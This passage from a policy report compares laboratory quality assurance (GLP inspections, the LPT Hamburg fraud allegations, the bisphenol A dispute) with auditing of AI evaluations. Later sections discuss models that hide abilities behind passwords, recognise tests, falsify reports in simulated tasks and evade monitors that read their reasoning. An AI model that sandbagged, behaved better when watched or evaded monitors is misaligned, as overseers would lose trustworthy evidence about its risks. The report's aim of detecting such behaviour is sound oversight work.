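A QA unit can refuse to sign a report, but it can't stop managers from ignoring its findings. GLP therefore has government inspectors check the laboratory's work, including whether its QA unit does its job, and lets regulators disregard studies that don't meet its standards.

### Inspections and refusals

The FDA regularly inspects laboratories and audits their data, and it relies on documented GLP compliance when judging whether safety data are acceptable. Section 58.15 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a laboratory to admit FDA inspectors at reasonable times and let them copy its records, except the QA unit's findings.

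If the laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider the study in support of an application, but the company must still submit the results if another rule requires it to. A sweetener maker required to report an alarming rat study therefore can't withhold it by having the laboratory turn inspectors away.

The same principle would work for AI. A developer that did not let auditors read the transcripts of its network test could not cite the model's lack of successes as a reason to release it, but would still have to disclose any successes.

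*Over 35 years of good laboratory practice (GLP) in Germany* (2026), a notice from the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), reports that German inspectors have made almost 2,000 visits since August 1990. The programme now covers 146 laboratories, three of them international. To stay in it, a laboratory must apply for another inspection within three years of the last, as the Bavarian administrative appeal court (VGH München) explains in *Keine Rechtsgrundlage für die Mitteilung einer Landesbehörde* (2022). Inspecting 146 laboratories every three years takes about 49 visits a year, and the long-run average is about 55, so the authorities seem to keep to the cycle.

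In Germany, sixteen state authorities share GLP monitoring with a federal bureau at the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), and they may not all judge laboratories the same way. To make their inspections more uniform, the environment ministry has drafted new instructions, the *Allgemeine Verwaltungsvorschrift zum Verfahren der behördlichen Überwachung*.

Even regular inspections cover only a small part of a laboratory's work. Suppose a laboratory completes 50 studies a year, and inspectors visit every three years and audit five of the studies completed since their last visit. Each study then has a 1 in 30 chance of being audited. The AI developer in the earlier example, with 480 evaluations a year, would complete 1,440 evaluations and release 36 models between visits. With five audits per visit, each evaluation would have a 1 in 288 chance of being audited.

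Inspectors who come this rarely can't replace a QA unit that follows studies as they happen. They can check that the unit exists, that it inspects what it claims to inspect and that its signed statements match the archive. They also give managers a reason to take the unit seriously, but only if bad inspection results have serious consequences.

### From one rejected study to disqualification

The FDA can respond to bad work in several ways, which differ greatly in severity.

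| Action | What the FDA must establish | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one study | The laboratory did not follow GLP in that study | The study can't support an application, but the laboratory keeps its status |
| Disqualify the laboratory | It broke the rules, this harmed the validity of its studies, and lesser measures have failed or probably would | No study begun afterwards can support an application, and the FDA may presume that earlier ones are unacceptable |
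| Go to court | A breach of the relevant civil or criminal law | The laboratory, the sponsor or both face a case, whether or not the FDA disqualifies anyone |

Disqualifying a laboratory is deliberately difficult. The FDA's commissioner must make all three findings in the table, and the laboratory is entitled to a hearing first. Poor record-keeping is not grounds for disqualification if the studies are sound.

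Disqualifying a laboratory can affect products already on sale. The FDA may re-examine any application that relies on the laboratory's studies, even one it has approved. If a study was essential to the decision, the FDA may require the company to show that the laboratory's failings did not affect the study. If the company can't, the FDA disregards the data, which can justify withdrawing approval.

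This shift in the burden of proof gives sponsors a strong reason to choose laboratories carefully. Even if the sweetener company acted honestly, it could lose its product because a contractor forged someone else's study. The shift also makes up for some of the gaps between inspections, because inspectors who find serious fraud in one study can cast doubt on hundreds of others.

A disqualified laboratory can be reinstated if it explains in writing what it has corrected and satisfies the FDA commissioner that its future work will comply. The FDA may require a new inspection first. A sponsor that drops a laboratory from a study in a submitted application must tell the FDA why within 15 working days.

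It is harder to establish how often regulators use these powers. BfR's notice counts inspections but not sanctions. The FDA's 1984 review counted major departures from GLP, but a major departure need not lead to disqualification. Even if an accurate count of disqualifications were low, it could mean that laboratories behave well, that inspectors miss violations, or that regulators prefer to reject individual studies instead of disqualifying the laboratory.

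### Accepting another country's studies

Inspections also have a commercial use. Under an OECD agreement known as mutual acceptance of data, companies don't have to repeat a rat study for each government. The agreement covers only laboratories that a national authority monitors and has found to comply with GLP. Some countries outside the OECD have joined it.

The Clinical Trial Coordination Group's *Recommendation paper on principles of Good Laboratory Practices* (2024) covers companies' applications to begin trials on people in the European Union. The company lists its main laboratory safety studies in a table, with the dates, the laboratories' addresses and whether an authority has inspected the laboratories. Regulators ask for any missing information and reject the application if the company doesn't supply it.

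Regulators can't pause the review period for such an application while they wait for an audit of a particular study. Instead, they rely on a full inspection of the laboratory, which must have taken place within three years before or after the study was completed. The inspection must include audits of some studies, because a tour of the building and its equipment wouldn't show whether reports matched the raw data.

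The inspection must also have covered the relevant area of expertise, so a laboratory can't rely on a good record in rat studies to support work in a different area. If a laboratory leaves the monitoring programme, for instance because it closes, nobody has confirmed the status of the studies it completed after its last successful inspection. If the laboratory is in a country outside the system, inspectors from an EU country must have carried out the inspection.

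AI developers might welcome a similar arrangement. They release the same model in many countries at once, and each additional government that examines the transcripts adds to the risk that dangerous material will leak. If one trusted authority inspected the evaluations, others could accept its findings. But governments would first need common rules and inspectors whose work they trusted. The OECD adopted its rule about monitoring eight years after the common Principles.

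The rule about areas of expertise would carry over well to AI evaluations, since an inspector who has audited a developer's hacking tests has learned little about its trials with human volunteers. The three-year window would be too long, because a developer can replace its testing software, evaluation team and models several times in that period.

### A Bavarian dispute over the GLP label

A regulator that relies on mutual acceptance must be able to trust a laboratory's claim that its study complied with GLP. German law makes it a crime to issue or use a false GLP statement, but a dispute that began in 2020 showed that this crime is narrow.

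In early 2019 a company that analyses biological samples moved its GLP departments into a sister company. The sister company received its own GLP certificate, and the original company returned its old one. The original company went on measuring traces of bacterial DNA in samples for a client developing allergy treatments. It stated in its reports that the studies had followed GLP and, in a footnote, that it belonged to the national monitoring programme.

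In March 2020 the company applied for a certificate of its own. Officials at the Bavarian state office for health and food safety read the company's master schedule and found finished studies listed as GLP work. On 23 June the office told the company that it regarded the GLP statement in one report as a crime. The office planned to report "serious GLP non-compliance" in all the finished studies to BfR, which would inform the OECD. The company had until 1 p.m. the next day to respond.

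The company went to court. In VG Ansbach's *Einstweiliger Rechtsschutz auf Unterlassung einer Meldung über serious GLP non-compliance* (2020), the administrative court stopped the notice because officials had looked at the documents of one study and assumed the others were the same. It ordered them to obtain the plans and reports of all 23 studies before going further.

The office obtained the reports and announced the notice again in July. It argued that no valid certificate covered any of the studies. Fourteen of them dated from before the old certificate lapsed, but the office believed that certificate covered reading DNA sequences, not measuring the amount of DNA. The court blocked the notice again in VG Ansbach's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen die Meldung eines schwerwiegenden Verstoßes* (2021), finding that it would harm the company's business and that no law authorised it.

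VGH München dismissed the office's appeal in March 2022. The judges reasoned that the GLP principles govern how a laboratory works and don't require it to hold a certificate, so a laboratory without one can follow the principles and say that it did. The crime is to claim that a study followed the principles when it didn't, and a missing certificate was not enough to establish it. These were interim rulings, and the courts did not decide whether the company had done the tests well.

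The distinction is logical, but a regulator who reads the footnote could still assume that inspectors have visited. In May 2023 the German federal government proposed changing the law in its *Entwurf eines Vierten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Chemikaliengesetzes* (2023). Under the bill, only a laboratory with a valid certificate covering a study could publicly call that study GLP-compliant, and violators could be fined. Authorities could also formally declare a single study non-compliant, and the laboratory would have to tell its client at once. The government explained that more and more private organisations were issuing their own GLP certificates, which left people unsure what a certificate proved.

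AI developers use phrases such as "externally tested" and "independent review" that have no comparable definition. Either phrase could describe six months of work with full access to the company's records, or a week with a public version of the model. If QA statements became common in system cards, a developer could print one without having anything like a GLP unit. The Bavarian case suggests defining the label in law before companies start using it, and deciding in advance who may publicly declare that a company has misused it.

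### Legal duties on AI developers

The European Commission has the legal powers most like a GLP regulator's. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, it can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set these enforcement powers to start in August 2026. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Those that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report, including evaluations, on each of their most capable models.

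California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on requiring large developers to publish information. They must publish a safety framework, and when they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer has followed its own framework. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

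This prohibition resembles the German crime of issuing an untrue GLP statement and has the same weakness. A prosecutor has to prove that the statement was false, which is difficult if nobody kept the records. A signed QA statement would help because it commits a named person to specific facts, such as the number of runs, that investigators can compare with the computer logs.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The agreed version requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

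Neither state requires officials to accept an evaluation before a developer releases a model. If the FDA rejects an essential rat study, the sweetener maker can't get approval until it does another. By contrast, a developer in California could keep selling its model during a dispute over a fine, even if an official had found that its network test was done badly.

### Outsiders inside the companies

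Some developers now let in outside assessors voluntarily. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR employees much the same access as its own staff. It compared them to the examiners bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. That is a clear improvement on the earlier review of its Risk Report, when it could have blocked publication. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

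OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

An embedded assessor could do several things that a GLP inspector does, such as choosing a past evaluation without warning and tracing its result back to the transcripts. The assessor may understand the science better than a GLP inspector. But a bank examiner has legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. A laboratory that refuses an FDA inspection loses the use of its study, while an AI developer that ended such an arrangement would mainly damage its reputation.

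Developers have also promised outside checks on whether they follow their own procedures. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it had kept the policy's main procedural commitments. As under GLP, the review was to assess procedure and not outcomes. To be useful to outsiders, such a review would have to be published with a list of what the reviewer examined. Anthropic's own review found the four lapses it disclosed from its first year under the policy, and readers cannot know whether an outside reviewer would have found more.

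### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want to turn such arrangements into a profession. In their January 2026 proposal, private auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, protects them from theft and makes decisions about safety.

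The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- AAL-1 matches the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the baseline for all frontier developers.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more confidential information, depends less on the company's word and takes in more of the organisation. They want the leading companies to reach it soon.
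- AAL-3 and AAL-4 take still less for granted. At the top level, an auditor could rule out deception serious enough to matter. Neither level is feasible yet.

In the invented network test, an auditor at a low level would probably accept the developer's statement that its logs showed 16 runs. At a higher level, the auditor could examine how the developer had allocated its computers and look for runs missing from the logs. At the highest level, the auditor could rule out a secret test on machines unknown to the QA inspector, which no QA unit can do.

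The proposal differs from both a QA unit and a GLP authority.

| | Internal QA unit | GLP monitoring authority | Proposed AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs it? | The laboratory | The government | A private company or nonprofit |
| What does it examine? | Individual studies and the processes they share | The laboratory and a selection of its studies | The whole company |
| When? | During the study and before the report appears | Every few years | At intervals, after major changes and through continuous automated checks |
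| Does it judge the science? | No | No; the regulator's scientists do | Yes, and it can set its own measures |
| Who sees the full findings? | Managers and the study director | The authority and the laboratory | The board, executives and sometimes regulators |
| What can it refuse? | Its signature | A finding of compliance | A favourable conclusion |

Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change. For example, a conclusion about one checkpoint would expire when the company replaced that checkpoint. This suits AI much better than a three-year window, but somebody has to notice the change. A QA unit that checks the checkpoint's fingerprint before each test would be well placed to do so.

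The proposal's weak point is that the company under audit usually pays the auditor. The safeguards include standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. Brundage and colleagues also call for new ways of paying auditors and for an official "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. GLP avoids some of this problem by using government inspectors, although governments may struggle to hire people who understand frontier models.

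### Is a QA unit worth having without a regulator?

All the encouraging evidence about QA units comes from laboratories that also faced inspectors and knew that the FDA could reject their studies. Nobody has shown that the units would have worked as well without this outside oversight. At an AI developer with no such regulator, a manager could read an unwelcome finding and still release the model as planned.

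A unit with no enforcement behind it might even do harm, because readers may trust a signed statement more than they should, and legislators may decide that companies already have enough oversight. Brundage and colleagues similarly fear that their own proposal could decline into a "checkbox exercise".

But companies would like to fix many of the errors in their AI evaluations, and a colleague who catches such an error before publication doesn't need the power to punish anyone. For example, nobody at Anthropic wanted a quotation from the wrong model in a system card, and OpenAI gained nothing obvious from misconfiguring a health test.

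If a manager overruled an inspector, the unit would also still have the finding on file when an embedded assessor, a court or the European Commission asked for it. An authority created in 2028 could examine evaluations from 2027 only if somebody had kept the plans, logs and reasons for exclusions, so developers would need to start keeping these records before a regulator exists.

An internal unit is therefore worth having now to guard against mistakes, but it is weak protection against a company that wants to mislead. The unit needs someone outside the company, not necessarily a licensing agency like the FDA, who can penalise the company for a bad or unsigned evaluation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments write audits into their purchasing rules and require frontier developers to insure against AI risks. A defence ministry could refuse to buy a model unless an auditor had seen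 its QA records, and an insurer could charge more if runs were missing without explanation. Neither could keep the model off the market, but managers would have to consider the possible loss of a contract before they overruled the unit's inspector.

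## What quality assurance fails to catch: LPT Hamburg and the question of validity

The Laboratory of Pharmacology and Toxicology (LPT) in Hamburg had GLP status, which requires study directors, a QA unit and regular visits from government inspectors. Former employees say that people there replaced dead animals and rewrote results, as early as 2005 and as late as 2019. If they are right, the study directors, the QA unit and the inspectors all missed it.

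GLP has a second limit, unrelated to fraud. A laboratory can follow its study plan exactly, record everything honestly and still use a test that was unlikely to find the harm.

### The allegations against LPT

LPT was one of Germany's largest contract laboratories, with about 175 employees at three sites. From December 2018 to March 2019, an undercover worker for the animal-rights group SOKO Tierschutz was employed at LPT's site in Mienenbüttel, Lower Saxony. *Dangerous Confidence in "Good Laboratory Practice"*, by the environmental group Global 2000, sets out what the worker and later witnesses told FAKT, a German television news programme.

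On 15 October 2019, FAKT broadcast the worker's account of a monkey called 31m in a drug study for a South Korean company. The study's papers gave 31m's tattoo number, but the monkey in the cage had a different one. Colleagues told him that the real 31m had died of a prolapsed bowel after six weeks and that staff had replaced it with a monkey a year older. According to notes he made from memory, they also said that staff exchanged the tattoo numbers at the final dissection. The state agency responsible for animal experiments told FAKT that LPT had reported neither a death nor a replacement.

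Four former employees then contacted the programme, which broadcast their accounts in November:

- At the site in Schleswig-Holstein, rats died a few days into a short study, and staff replaced them instead of recording the deaths.
- A woman who had worked in Hamburg said she had forged study records herself. When results did not meet expectations, somebody marked the unwelcome values. She then filled in a blank form with new values, the old date and her signature.
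- The head of haematology from 2003 to 2005 described another dead monkey, in a study of a cancer drug. Staff cut out its tattoo and later put it with the organs of the replacement.
- A research assistant who joined in 2004 said that tumours found in the tests had become inflammations in the study reports.

Three of the five accounts are more believable because they describe the same trick, which IBT's staff had also used, and two of those three are more than ten years apart. But the former employees came forward after seeing the first broadcast, which may have influenced what they remembered. The undercover worker saw the wrong tattoo himself but only heard about the death.

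### What the authorities established

The authorities acted much faster on animal welfare than on the data. The Lower Saxony agency filed a criminal complaint as soon as it learned of the video footage, according to the state government's answer to a parliamentary question in the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Verstöße gegen den Tierschutz im Tierversuchslabor Mienenbüttel* (2019). Officials searched all three sites on 25 November 2019. On 16 January 2020 the local district withdrew LPT's licence to keep animals at Mienenbüttel. LPT challenged the withdrawal in court but later dropped the case, according to the government's answer in the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Was passiert mit dem möglicherweise verseuchten LPT-Gelände in Mienenbüttel?* (2020).

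The district withdrew the licence under animal welfare law, so the decision is not a finding that anybody falsified a study. There is less evidence on whether anybody did. GLP inspectors had visited LPT in September 2019, a month before the first broadcast. They audited six studies, one of them chosen by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), and found no relevant deviations, according to the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Welche Studien zu Pestiziden wurden vom Tierversuchslabor LPT in Mienenbüttel durchgeführt?* (2020). After the broadcasts, the inspectors asked for further evidence and began auditing more studies. They put off their final verdict until they had that evidence and the results of the criminal investigation.

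LPT said that an inspection in December 2019 had been unable to confirm any manipulation. This is the company's own account, and an inspector can fail to confirm a forgery because it was done skillfully.

The criminal investigation did not settle the matter either. Prosecutors in Stade, near Mienenbüttel, passed the fraud case to their colleagues in Hamburg "without concrete investigations" of their own, as the justice ministry put it in the Niedersächsischer Landtag's *Was wurde aus den Ermittlungen zu den Missständen im Tierversuchslabor Mienenbüttel?* (2021). The Stade prosecutors' animal welfare case was still open in October 2021, and they had waited almost two years for a veterinary report. Neither the Hamburg prosecutors nor the GLP inspectors appear to have published an outcome since.

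A court ruling allowed LPT's Hamburg laboratory to resume work in 2020, according to Cruelty Free International's *LPT laboratory allowed to reopen*. The company later changed its name to Provivo Biosciences and planned to close its remaining sites by the end of 2022, according to the group's *German animal testing facility exposed in our investigation will close in 2022*.

### The glyphosate studies

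Regulators had used some of LPT's work to assess the weedkiller glyphosate. Global 2000 attributed 21 of the roughly 150 new GLP studies in the EU's assessment report to LPT. Fourteen carried LPT's code in their report numbers, and the other seven had the same authors and dated from the same period. *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020), from the German risk institute BfR, reports 24 LPT studies among more than 900 other studies and publications. LPT's share is about 14% in the first count and less than 3% in the second, because the first covers only new GLP studies and the second includes the published literature. Neither percentage measures how much the assessment's conclusion depended on LPT.

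Most of the 24 studies concerned short-term effects or irritation of the skin and eyes. Three tested for genetic mutations, and none were long-term toxicity studies, which provide the main evidence on whether a chemical causes cancer. BfR therefore saw no reason to question its overall assessment. This argument is reasonable whether or not anybody forged the studies, but it doesn't apply to the drugs that LPT tested, for which LPT's studies may have been much more important.

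In March 2020, the Dutch authority, Ctgb, published the position of the four countries about to reassess glyphosate for the EU: France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden. They would reject LPT's studies if there was proof of fraud or serious doubt about the laboratory's procedures, but so far they had "only a suspicion". The Assessment Group on Glyphosate's *Procedure and outcome of the draft Renewal Assessment Report on glyphosate* (2021) reports that the new dossier contained almost all the studies from earlier approvals and that glyphosate met the criteria. It does not mention LPT, so a reader can't tell whether the assessors kept, dropped or gave less weight to LPT's studies. According to EFSA, the EU has now approved glyphosate until 15 December 2033.

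The group was waiting for proof from an investigation that nobody seems to have finished. An AI developer whose contractor was accused of inventing test runs, for example, shouldn't wait for a court. It could immediately work out whether it would have made the same release decision without the contractor's results, and publish the answer.

### What each layer could have seen

If the account of monkey 31m is true, the study director would have received the replacement's weights and blood results under the dead monkey's number. An animal a year older might have weighed noticeably more in week seven than 31m had in week six, and an attentive director could have asked why. But someone willing to swap a monkey could also have altered a few weights, and the director might have ordered the swap.

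The QA unit would have compared the final report with the raw data and found that they agreed. Its best chance to catch the problem was before the dissection, while the monkey was still alive to check. According to the undercover worker, the wrong monkey sat in the cage for months with the wrong tattoo. An inspector who picked that cage and read the number on the animal's chest would have found the problem in a minute.

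Inspectors from the monitoring authority mostly see finished studies, so they would have needed physical evidence. If LPT had kept blood samples from the first weeks, a DNA test could have shown that the blood and the archived organs came from different animals. A breeder's delivery records might have revealed an extra monkey. A second pathologist could have reread the slides for the tumours that were relabelled as inflammations. Audits do not routinely include these checks, and only a specific suspicion would justify their cost.

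The sponsor was in South Korea and would have received a tidy report with a signed QA statement. Sponsors can send their own people to watch a study. An honest company has good reason to, because patients could later be injured if animal deaths are hidden, but a less scrupulous one might prefer not to know that an animal died.

The regulator that receives a study sees even less. *GLP Studies Verification by EFSA* (Van Haver and Magrans Sorio, 2025) describes the checks that EFSA has applied since January 2025 to applications for food products other than pesticides. For every study said to follow GLP, staff check the study director's signed statement, the QA unit's signed certificate, and whether the laboratory had GLP status for that kind of work at the time. A forged study from LPT could have passed all three checks. EFSA examines some studies in more depth, selecting them because the first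 check found problems, because the laboratory has a bad record, or at random. LPT had a good record in September 2019, so a forged study would probably have been examined in depth only if it had been selected at random.

Although BfR wrote in 2020 that the GLP rules make falsification possible only with "high effort and criminal energy", the forgeries described in these accounts took modest effort. The woman in Hamburg needed only a blank form and a pen. But the forgers also needed many colleagues to keep quiet, and at LPT people apparently did so for years.

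Most of these checks compare one record with another, so they catch people who make mistakes or forge carelessly. To catch a careful forger, somebody has to compare the record with something the forger doesn't control. This is easier for AI developers than for animal laboratories. Staff can put one animal's tattoo on another, but software calculates a checkpoint's digital fingerprint from the files themselves, so a different checkpoint gives a different fingerprint. This helps only if the server calculates and records the fingerprint automatically, because a researcher who types it into a form could enter another checkpoint's fingerprint.

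### Insiders and surprise checks

All five accounts came from people who had worked at LPT. A tip had started the IBT case too. The former research assistant told FAKT that he had reported his concerns in person to the responsible authority a few months after leaving in mid-2005. The authority replied that its current staff knew of no such indications and that it kept files for only ten years. If he is right, he warned officials 14 years before the broadcasts, and nobody can now establish what they did about it.

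A regulator or AI company should therefore give every such report a reference number, tell the person what happened to it and keep the file as long as anyone relies on the tests it concerns. California's SB 53 goes some way towards this. Large developers must give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on the company's response, and the law protects those who go to the attorney general instead. At LPT, though, the first warning to reach the public came from a worker who had taken the job to investigate. At an AI developer, contractors who grade transcripts or engineers who maintain the computers might be the ones who notice a faked run, so the channel should be open to them as well.

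Surprise checks would help because a forger can't prepare for them. German laboratories have to apply for their regular inspections, so they know roughly when to expect visitors. Global 2000 cites an unnamed source who says inspectors were at LPT up to two or three times a year. If that is true, more visits of the same kind would have achieved little. One unannounced visit to the monkey house to check tattoo numbers against a list might have achieved more.

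An assessor at an AI company can repeat a test more easily than a toxicologist, who would need another two years and hundreds more animals to repeat a two-year rat study. Suppose a system card reports that a model solved 31% of a set of 200 security puzzles. The assessor picks this result without warning, loads the checkpoint from the archive and runs each puzzle once. If the reported figure is accurate, the model should solve about 62, and random variation would rarely take the number below 49 or above 75. If the model solves 110, either somebody invented the first result or the two tests differed in a way that the company has to explain.

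### When regulators reject the data

In other cases regulators have found enough evidence to act. In 2016 the FDA told drug companies it would not accept studies from Semler Research, a laboratory in Bangalore, after inspectors found that staff had substituted and manipulated blood samples. The European Medicines Agency recommended suspending medicines that relied on Semler's work. These studies compared generic drugs with the originals in human volunteers, so they came under different rules from the rat study. As in the LPT allegations, though, the samples did not come from the individuals named on the labels.

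In a later case, in February 2024, the FDA warned medical device makers that some outside laboratories were supplying safety test data they had fabricated or copied from other companies' applications. In May 2025 it told two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link Technology Testing and an institute linked to Soochow University, that it would reject all their study data until they had dealt with the problem. The FDA has since also warned of falsified drug data from outside laboratories, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

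The FDA was well placed to notice copying because it receives applications from many competing companies. A sponsor sees only its own report, in which copied figures look normal. Nobody holds a comparable collection of AI test results. An outside evaluator that works with several developers could compare their transcripts, but it would need each developer's permission to use confidential material this way.

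Repeating a test or comparing it with others can expose invented numbers but not a bad test. If the testers' prompts were too weak to bring out a dangerous ability, an assessor who uses the same prompts will get the same reassuring score.

### The bisphenol A dispute

In 2009, toxicologists argued over a similar problem with bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical that weakly imitates the hormone oestrogen and is used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. The FDA had concluded in a draft assessment that BPA was safe at the levels people consume. The FDA and EFSA gave special weight to two industry-funded GLP studies, and much less to a large number of academic studies, many of which had reported effects at low doses.

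John Peterson Myers and colleagues argued in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices*, published in Environmental Health Perspectives, that the agencies had mistaken GLP for a sign of good science. The rules ensure that a laboratory keeps proper records, but they don't require it to use the most sensitive method available or require anyone else to reproduce the result. Myers and colleagues thought that sensitive methods and replication mattered most.

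One of their examples was the choice of animal in the first of the two GLP studies, a strain of rat that they said responds only weakly to oestrogen. If a rat barely reacts to oestrogen itself, we learn very little from its failure to react to a chemical that weakly mimics it. A QA inspector would have confirmed, correctly, that the laboratory used the strain named in the study plan, but that would not have shown whether the strain was suitable.

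The usual remedy is a positive control, a group of animals that receives a substance already known to cause the effect. If that group shows no effect, the test is too insensitive to show that another substance doesn't cause it. The second GLP study, in mice, did include a group that received a natural oestrogen.

Rochelle Tyl, the study director of both, replied in the same journal later that year. She distinguished exploratory research from the studies that regulators need for a safety decision. An academic team may test one or two dose levels on a few animals, by injection instead of in food, and measure something whose importance for health nobody has established. That can be a good way to discover a possible hazard. A study that follows official test guidelines uses many more animals, a range of dose levels and measurements that other laboratories have validated. Tyl wanted scientists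 to validate the newer measurements and add them to the guidelines, and to follow up small early effects in long studies to see whether they led to harm.

She was right that a surprising result from eight animals is a poor basis for banning a chemical. But this is an argument for large, well-designed studies, which need not follow GLP. Myers and colleagues had a strong case on the narrower question in their title. A GLP label is a reason to believe that the rats had the recorded weights, but not that those rats could have revealed the harm.

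Better records did not end the dispute over BPA. American agencies later ran a joint programme in which a government laboratory did a large GLP study and academic teams examined animals from the same experiment. When the main results came out in 2018, the FDA took them as support for BPA's safety, but several of the academics disagreed. In 2023 EFSA cut the amount it considers safe to consume by a factor of 20,000, largely because of effects on the immune system in mice. BfR disagreed with EFSA's reasoning.

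Glyphosate has prompted a similar argument. Global 2000 counted 46 GLP studies from manufacturers and 72 published studies or tests on whether glyphosate damages genes. All but one of the GLP studies found no damage, while most of the published ones found some. The group objects that regulators automatically treated the GLP studies as reliable and rated the others lower. The difference in results is suspicious, but it doesn't show which side is wrong, because manufacturers have an interest in finding no effect and journals are more likely to publish studies that find one. The Assessment Group on Glyphosate also gives a legitimate reason to distrust some published toxicology studies, which is that they did not properly report the dose or the product tested.

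EFSA's newer checklist separates the two questions. Staff first decide whether a study has any GLP problems. If it does, or if something remains unclear, scientists judge whether the study is valid, and they may accept it despite GLP problems. The weakness is that only doubtful studies reach this scientific stage. The validity of a perfectly documented study on an insensitive rat would be checked only in the ordinary risk assessment, where Myers and colleagues thought regulators were too trusting.

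### AI tests that follow the plan and mislead

An AI evaluation can fail in the same way, and weak elicitation is the closest parallel to the insensitive rat. The testers follow their plan, the model fails every task, and they report the failures accurately. The records don't show whether the model would have succeeded with better prompts or more compute.

AI researchers can also use a positive control. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. A developer could do the same before a real evaluation. Suppose a locked model solves 60% of the tasks with the password, but the evaluation team, which doesn't know the password, gets it to solve only 20%. The team's methods have missed two-thirds of an ability the model is known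 to have, so a score of zero on the model being evaluated would be weak evidence of safety. A good result on the control would be less conclusive, because a real model may hide or lack an ability in a way that is harder to undo.

Contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, distorts results in different directions. In a biology test, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. In an alignment test, it makes the model look safer than it is, because a model trained on the scenario and a description of how a good model behaves may give the approved response only in that scenario.

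A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even if the test is new to it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, reports that the model showed more signs than earlier ones of knowing that it was being evaluated. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in real use, or hide what it can do. Rats don't pose this problem, because they can't work out that they are in a safety study.

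Suppose a developer runs 200 simulated office tasks to see whether a model will falsify a report. In 80 runs the model writes that the situation looks like a test, and it never falsifies the report in those runs. In the other 120 it does so six times. The overall rate is 3%, but the rate in runs where it voiced no suspicion is 5%, which is probably a better guide to its behaviour with customers. Even the 5% figure is unreliable, because the model may have been suspicious in some of those 120 runs without writing it down, and the tasks that looked like tests may have been less tempting even if the model had suspected nothing.

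A QA inspector can flag part of each problem without judging the science.

| Problem | What a procedural check could flag | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The team skipped the positive control, used less computing than planned or stopped trying new prompts early | A better method that nobody on the team thought of |
| Contaminated questions | Nobody searched the training data for the questions, or the questions were public before training began | Paraphrased questions, and training on very similar tasks |
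| Recognising a test | File names or instructions gave the test away, or the report omits how often the model said it suspected one | A model that recognises the test and doesn't write it down |

The last gap may be growing. The same system card reports that Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and a search for suspicious remarks relies on that reasoning too. Researchers can also look for signs of recognition in the model's internal calculations, but interpreting those signs requires specialists.

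The inspector can, however, require a specialist to make this judgment. The evaluation plan could include an entry, completed before the first run: "How do we know that this test would detect the ability or behaviour if the model had it?" The evaluation lead would answer it, and an expert from outside the team would sign a statement on whether the answer was convincing. An inspector can't tell whether the expert is right, but can easily check whether the entry was completed before the results arrived. The QA statement should say that the unit checked the records and did not assess whether the test was sensitive enough, so that nobody mistakes its signature for an answer to the question Myers and colleagues raised.

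## Risk-based quality management in clinical trials

Good Clinical Practice (GCP) is the standard for drug trials on people. It is separate from the standard for animal studies and takes a lighter approach to checking. GCP is meant to protect the people in a trial and make the results reliable. The current text is *Guideline for Good Clinical Practice E6(R3)* (2025), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines.

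A large trial may take place at 200 hospitals and clinics, called sites. A doctor called the investigator runs each site, and staff copy results from patients' medical records into electronic forms for the sponsor. The sponsor sends monitors to check the work. In source data verification, a monitor compares the forms with the medical records, entry by entry.

Monitoring visits to trial sites became standard in the 1990s, at least in industry-run trials, after several well-known frauds, according to *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*. Many sponsors aimed to check every entry against the source records. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* cites estimates that this checking takes 46% of monitors' on-site time and accounts for 25 to 40% of a trial's cost.

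### What full checking changed

*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 completed studies from 53 sponsors. Sites or sponsors corrected only 3.7% of entries by any method. In the median study, source data verification led to corrections in 1.1% of entries. Most of its authors worked for drug companies, which pay for monitoring, and the others worked for a company that sells trial software, so they had an interest in the result. They also couldn't separate important entries from trivial ones.

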